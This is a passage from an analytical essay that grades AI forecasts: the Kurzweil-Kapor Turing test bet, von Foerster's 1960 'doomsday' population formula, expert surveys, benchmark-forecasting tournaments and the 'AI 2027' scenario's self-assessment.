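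Turing left many details open, so Kurzweil set them out in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002). Three judges each interview one computer and three people, spending two hours with each, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all. The computer must then meet two conditions:

1. At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
2. When the judges rank all four candidates from least to most human, the computer's median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

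A committee of Kurzweil, Kapor and a neutral third member, or appointed substitutes, chooses the judges and writes the detailed procedures. Each session includes at least three rounds of interviews and voting, but the published rules do not specify how many rounds the computer must win. The committee could therefore have to settle a dispute after a close result.

Language models have passed much easier versions of the Turing test. In a 2025 study at the University of California San Diego, each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then chose which was human. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* explains that the researchers told the models to play a particular character. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had these instructions, judges chose it over the real person 73 per cent of the time, a figure that Human or Not's *When Large Language Models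 Pass the Turing Test* also reports.

This was a real achievement, since a perfect imitation should win only about half the time. But the judges were not very demanding. Neuroscience News' *Advanced AI Passes the Turing Test for the First Time* reports that they picked ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot, as the human about 23 per cent of the time. A two-hour interview gives a judge 24 times as long to find contradictions, test the machine's memory or return to a suspicious answer. Marcus also objects in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test* that fooling ordinary people does not show that a model could fool a trained judge.

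Kurzweil has been strict about what counts as passing the Turing test. When the chatbot Eugene Goostman supposedly passed in 2014, he published a transcript of his own conversation with it and rejected the claim. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected a long period of dubious announcements before a machine really passed. Rapaport (2026) describes continuing disagreement about whether language models have passed and what it would mean if they had.

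The bet was still undecided in April 2026, though forecasters in 2025 leaned towards Kurzweil. In September 2025, the 524 people who had answered Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave an 85 per cent chance that an AI would pass under the bet's rules before 2030. In July, traders on Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* put his chance at 60 per cent. The Manifold question also requires the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, to announce that he has won, so a dispute or delay could count against him.

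Winning would not prove that AI matched humans at everything. Ben Bergen, a co-author of the San Diego study, thinks the test increasingly measures how humanlike a machine seems rather than how intelligent it is. A model could imitate an ordinary person for two hours and still be a poor scientist, and a highly intelligent one could fail because it answered too quickly or knew too much.

### Credit for the date

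In his 2010 report, Kurzweil imagined a machine that failed the test in 2029 and passed in 2033. He conceded that Kapor would then win the money, but argued that his own vision would still be essentially correct because his critics expected success to take centuries. This argument is reasonable against people who thought the goal was hopelessly distant. Rennie reported at the time that neuroscientists and AI researchers considered the 2029 date highly unrealistic. If AI matches people at most intellectual work by the early 2030s, Kurzweil will have been much closer than they were.

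His reasoning deserves less credit. According to AI Impacts' summary, he expected the resolution of brain scanners to double every year and models of the brain to improve soon afterwards. He thought engineers could then reproduce human intelligence, given enough computing power. AI companies instead built their systems without a working model of the brain.

Kurzweil was right that cheaper computing would make powerful AI possible, but wrong about how developers would use it. If his 2029 date turns out to be right, it will be partly because his errors offset each other, since hardware improved more slowly than he expected but developers did not have to wait for neuroscience. Calling the prediction false in that case would be too harsh, because computing power was half of his argument, though Luu notes that, on a strict reading, a prediction is false if it comes true by a different mechanism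 from the one the forecaster described.

Even if his prediction for 2029 came fully true, it would do little to support the 2045 date, because merging people with machines depends on biology and nanotechnology, where his predictions have been much less reliable than in software.

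## How other forecasts have fared

Kurzweil is the best known of many people who have predicted a year for the singularity or for a machine that outperforms people at everything. Most of the others' dates that have passed were too early. Forecasts of AI systems' scores on particular tests a year or two ahead have more often been too low. The two kinds of forecast need separate scores because averaging them would partly cancel the errors and make forecasters look more accurate than they are.

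### Dates for a break in history

In 1965, Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but he claimed only better than even odds, so this one miss is only weak evidence that he forecast badly.

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He named the years because AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for three decades, and he did not want his own date to keep moving later. Greater-than-human intelligence did not arrive before 2005, and four years remain until 2030.

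Vinge relied on hardware trends, as Moravec had in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec estimated that a humanlike machine would need about 10 trillion operations per second, and he expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed by 2030. By Kurzweil's figures, $1,000 bought about 130 trillion calculations per second in 2023. The hardware therefore arrived ahead of his forecast, even by the tenfold higher requirement he adopted in 1998. Yet no $1,000 computer can do what a person can, and the most capable AI systems run in data centres. Moravec was right about the price of computing, but that doesn't establish how much computing intelligence requires.

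Musk said in 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years, and in 2024 that it would probably be smarter than any single person by 2025. He then moved the date to 2026. That year is nearly over, and nobody has shown a system that beats the best people at all intellectual work. He still deserves some credit for his 2020 forecast, because most researchers at the time expected far less progress over the next five years than there was.

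Anthropic expected "powerful AI", systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027, a date that is now close. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at around 6 per cent. It gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but called for a more precise one with earlier milestones to check.

### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

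In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois published a formula in which the world's population approaches infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date, the most exact of all the forecasts, has just passed. This is the model Thorstad compares with Bostrom's. It has the same mathematical form as the simplest models of an intelligence explosion, although it has nothing to do with machines.

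Fruit flies in a milk bottle stop multiplying when they run short of food and space. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population can improve its living conditions and grow faster still. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, with population in place of AI capability, their fit makes r about 2. The solution is

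N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. In 1960 there were 66.87 years to go. Raising that to the power 0.99 gives 64.1, and dividing 179 billion by 64.1 gives 2.8 billion people. In 2020 there were 6.87 years to go, and the same steps give 27 billion.

| Start of year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions, approximate) |
|---|---|---|
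| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| 2024 | 63 | 8.2 |

For three decades, the real population was ahead of the formula's forecast. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby's list of follow-up articles includes "Is Doomsday on Target?" from 1975 and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" from 1987. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) reports that the formula was more accurate than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and that population began to fall behind it around 1993. *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, by the mathematician Brad Willms, reports that population was still ahead in 1994. The formula and the population estimates differ by only a per cent or two around then, so both accounts could be right.

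Von Foerster's formula requires the growth rate to keep rising, from 1.5 per cent a year in 1960 to 2.1 per cent in 1980 and 14 per cent in 2020. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2 per cent in the early 1960s and had fallen to about 1.8 per cent by 1980. In the Slovenian report *'Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026'*, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says that von Foerster's picture was right at exactly the moment when it stopped being right. Anyone comparing growth rates could have seen the model failing more than ten years before it showed in the population total.

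Population growth slowed because families chose to have fewer children, and the global birth rate is now slightly under half its 1960 level. The blog post *End of the world in 2026?* instead faults the model for leaving out finite resources. Those limits would eventually stop any such growth, but food production kept up, and larger populations stopped producing faster growth long before the planet ran out of room. The same post also shows that a good fit is weak evidence for the date, since a version of the formula with doomsday around 2100 follows the data reasonably well too.

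Von Foerster and his colleagues thought their predicted date was becoming more certain. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, while they could predict it to within about ten. Successive estimates can converge on a date and still all be wrong, because each assumes that the same feedback loop will continue.

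Some coverage of the anniversary, such as UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026), describes the model as exponential, but an exponential model would have been much more accurate. Steady growth of 2 per cent a year from 1960 would have produced a world population of about 11 billion by now. The actual figure is around 8.3 billion, according to HeadTopics' *Doomsday-Prognose 2026*.

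Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population. He and his colleagues wanted governments to hold population steady, which they thought would require roughly halving the birth rate. The birth rate did fall by about half, though mostly without the control mechanism they had in mind. Their paper holds up better as a warning about what would happen if nothing changed than as a forecast.

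### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

People may remember these famous cases because they were so bold. In 2012, Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined a wider set of 257 predictions about AI, made from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) summarises the results. Even with dates beyond 2100 left out, the predicted dates had a standard deviation of 26 years for experts and 27 for everyone else. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after they were made. Predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern as those still open.

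They did not find that people pick dates just in time to save themselves from death, a suspicion often raised about Kurzweil. They also acknowledge that experts who publish predictions may differ from the rest of their field. If cautious researchers mostly keep quiet, a database of published dates will skew early.

The pattern in the study shows that a prediction of human-level AI in 20 years carries very little information, but not that such a prediction will always be wrong. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, the people who said "20 years" in 2010 will have been right, including some who said it out of habit.

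Armstrong and colleagues find this unsurprising. According to research on expertise, experts do well at repetitive tasks where they soon learn whether they were right, and badly at one-off problems without feedback. Forecasting human-level AI is the second kind of problem. Credentials were also a poor guide. The scientists who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, were about as expert as anyone could be, but they badly underestimated the problem. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in computing, correctly predicted in 1965 that the optimism of the time would fade.

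### Surveys and crowds

Surveying many researchers avoids the problem of who chooses to publish. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, found that the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. AI Impacts has since run the longest series of such surveys. It asks people who have published at leading AI conferences when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 352 respondents in 2016 gave a 50% chance by about 2061, the 738 in 2022 gave the same chance by 2060, and the 2,778 in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, gave it by 2047. The latest report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, covers the 2024 survey, and its subtitle describes advanced AI as coming "sooner than we thought".

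A 13-year jump in a single year suggests that the earlier answers had little basis, and so does the effect of wording. In 2023, AI Impacts also asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, and the answer was 2116, 69 years later than for every task. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could do every job, so the two dates should be close together. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the well-documented faults of expert surveys, along with the possibility that these surveys attract researchers who are optimistic about the field.

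Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, have moved both earlier and later. In early 2022 users expected "weakly general" AI in the early 2040s. Within months they brought that forward to about 2028, as impressive new models came out, and after GPT-4 to about 2026. Over the next three years the date slipped by about two years, to August 2028 as of July 2026. The forecast for a stronger form of general AI was about 2031 in early 2025, about 2033 later that year, and October 2032 in July 2026.

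Some of this movement has more to do with how the questions define general AI than with AI itself. To count as weakly general, a single system must, among other things, learn to play the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge. The stronger definition requires a system to assemble a complicated model car. An AI system could be doing most of the research at the company that built it and still fail both tests if nobody had trained it for those tasks.

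At least one long-range forecast erred on the late side. In 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra modelled when training a transformative AI system would become affordable, and her median estimate was about 2050. According to a later review, quoted in a reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing. But she assumed that algorithms would become 30 per cent more efficient each year, when the true figure was nearer 200 per cent. Over five years, that is the difference between a fourfold gain and a 240-fold one. She had said she was least sure of this input.

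### Next year's test scores

Forecasts about specific tests are much easier to score because the results are known soon. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran a tournament for experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier contests. Four of the questions were about AI benchmarks. When the institute scored them in 2025, it reported the probability each group had given to AI progressing as fast as it did.

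| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) by mid-2024 | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exam) by mid-2024 | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) by mid-2024 | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four happened. A single wave of progress in language models lies behind all of them, so the forecasters made something closer to one large mistake than four. The people with the best forecasting records were the furthest off.

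A different group did much better with forecasts made by the end of 2024. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals. Half of the group expected machines to outperform human workers at everything by 2030.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
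| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk rating to "medium" | 60% likely | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its model-autonomy rating to "medium" | 65% likely | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear rating to "high" | 30% likely | Yes |
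| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The median forecast was nearly perfect on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on the other two. Revenue was almost twice the forecast, while the share of Americans who called technology the country's most important problem was less than a third of what forecasters expected. Cotra, who finished third, scored her own forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence and found them somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and far too pessimistic about revenue. The 2025 results therefore do not fit very well with the usual story that enthusiasts overrate AI's usefulness and sceptics underrate its test scores.

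Epoch's respondents came largely through a newsletter about AI, and many already believed in rapid progress. They also had to forecast only one year ahead. Their results therefore don't show that forecasters in general improved between 2022 and 2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a newer panel of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts of the longest software task that an AI model would complete with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026. When the survey opened in April, the best model could manage tasks of 1.5 hours. Experts predicted 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. The experts' forecast implies doubling about every seven months, which matches METR's earlier trend. Anthropic was by then reporting a doubling time of about four months, which would give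 more than six hours by the end of the year. METR has had trouble measuring the strongest models, which may make the result hard to settle.

The superforecasters' median for eight-hour tasks at the same success rate was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. In 2022, superforecasters were the most cautious about AI. Perhaps they learned from their misses, though the panel is not made up of the same people.

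Some of the panel's figures are easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported a 23 per cent chance of a "rapid" scenario for AI by 2030, but a reader pointed out that the question had asked something else. According to the correction published with *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert expected 23 per cent of the panel to say, in 2030, that the rapid scenario was the closest match. An expert who was sure progress would be slow could still give that answer if they thought about a quarter of the panel would choose the rapid scenario.

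### "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, combines near-term numerical forecasts with specific dates for Good's intelligence explosion. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its coding early in 2027 and builds superintelligence by the end of that year.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, had some credibility as a forecaster. In 2021 he wrote a forecast of the next five years, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly all of it right. The exceptions it lists include US limits on chip exports and an AI that beat people at the board game Diplomacy, which both came earlier than he expected, and a wave of AI propaganda that did not come. A co-author of *AI 2027* wrote this assessment, so it calls for some caution.

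Lifland, another co-author, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the group wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, since every added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. The timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, so it was never the group's shared best guess.

AI Futures Project has twice graded its AI 2027 scenario by comparing the actual pace of progress with the predicted pace. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put overall progress at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted, and its valuation reached $500 billion some months later than predicted.

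Like Kurzweil, the forecasters marked their own predictions and had considerable choice in how to score them. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories would have raised the score to 75 per cent, or 84 per cent using the median. They chose the lower, category-based figure for their headline because nearly half of the predictions were about computing power. Progress on coding time horizons was 104 per cent of the predicted pace when measured against a central run of their model, but 66 per cent when measured against the curve they had published, which contained an error.

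In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70 and 90 per cent. It had also dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where SWE-bench had been a clear miss, so part of the increase may come from the change of questions. The project accepted that its section on mid-2026, in which China's government merges its AI projects and pours resources into them, looked like a miss, and named public attention to AI as its largest error. Revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario, according to an author's comment at Second Thoughts.

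"AI 2027" makes its most important prediction about how much AI will speed up AI research, and actual progress is behind that prediction. The scenario had AI making OpenBrain's software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. Its authors now think they overestimated the effect even for early 2025, when the story begins.

Kokotajlo's own dates have also moved in both directions. His forecasts got later during 2025, but in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he brought his median for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. He means an AI so good that a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. An honest forecaster should revise in both directions, but a date that moves by more than a year in one quarter is too unstable to plan around.

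By its authors' count, progress has been somewhat slower than the scenario predicted on the quantities they could measure. A takeoff during 2027 is still possible, and they wrote in early 2026 that even by the end of that year it would probably be hard to say with confidence whether one would begin.

### Benchmarks and the case for an explosion

Being right about benchmarks does not necessarily make a forecaster more reliable on other questions. In Epoch's survey, respondents who expected machines to outdo human workers by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it later. The small difference favoured the later group but was not statistically significant. Forecasters can also draw different conclusions from the same benchmark scores. Lifland and Ege Erdil disagree by decades about AGI, largely because they disagree about what those scores are worth.

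A result helps decide between two views only if they predict different things. Suppose someone gives an intelligence explosion a 20 per cent chance, and thinks a particular test score would be 1.2 times as likely if an explosion were coming as if it were not. After seeing that score, they should raise the chance to 23 per cent. Dozens of such scores would raise it little further if they all reflected the same steady trend.

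For two decades, von Foerster's formula predicted population more accurately than many demographers did, but its most interesting prediction, that growth would feed on itself for another 66 years, was wrong. Similarly, an AI forecaster who extends a trend correctly has shown that the trend continued while people did most of the research and budgets grew. In an explosion, the cause of the trend would change, so this success is limited evidence that one will happen.

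The run of underestimates still weakens any case against an intelligence explosion that assumed AI would soon stop improving. It is also a reason to discount the low probabilities that superforecasters gave to fast progress in 2022. It does not weaken the objections about experimental compute or about ideas getting harder to find, because both allow for years of rising scores.

Forecasts of how much AI speeds up its own developers would be a better test, and the AI Futures Project now gives these the most weight. Kokotajlo's median guesses are that AI already makes coders twice as fast, that the gain (the part above 1) doubles every five months, and that a 20-fold speed-up would amount to automated coding. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, a little over four doublings, which puts automated coding around May 2028. If today's speed-up is only 1.04 times, his rough lower bound, the date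 moves to spring 2030. A doubling time of ten months instead of five would delay the date about as much.

That doubling time is poorly supported because it relies on two surveys of Anthropic's staff, taken seven months apart, that used different kinds of average. One of them used the median for 30 heavy users of Claude Code. Two further methods, based on revenue and time horizons, give similar dates, which Kokotajlo finds somewhat reassuring. But the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Even if coding were automated by the forecast date, it would still be uncertain whether the returns to research were high enough for an intelligence explosion.

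The project's newer forecasts will also be harder to score, because they describe what would happen if AI development went as fast as is technically feasible. The forecasters announced this change openly and think it is more informative than guessing what governments will do. In the same month, however, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. If the forecast dates pass without an automated coder, someone will have to judge how much of the delay such restrictions caused.
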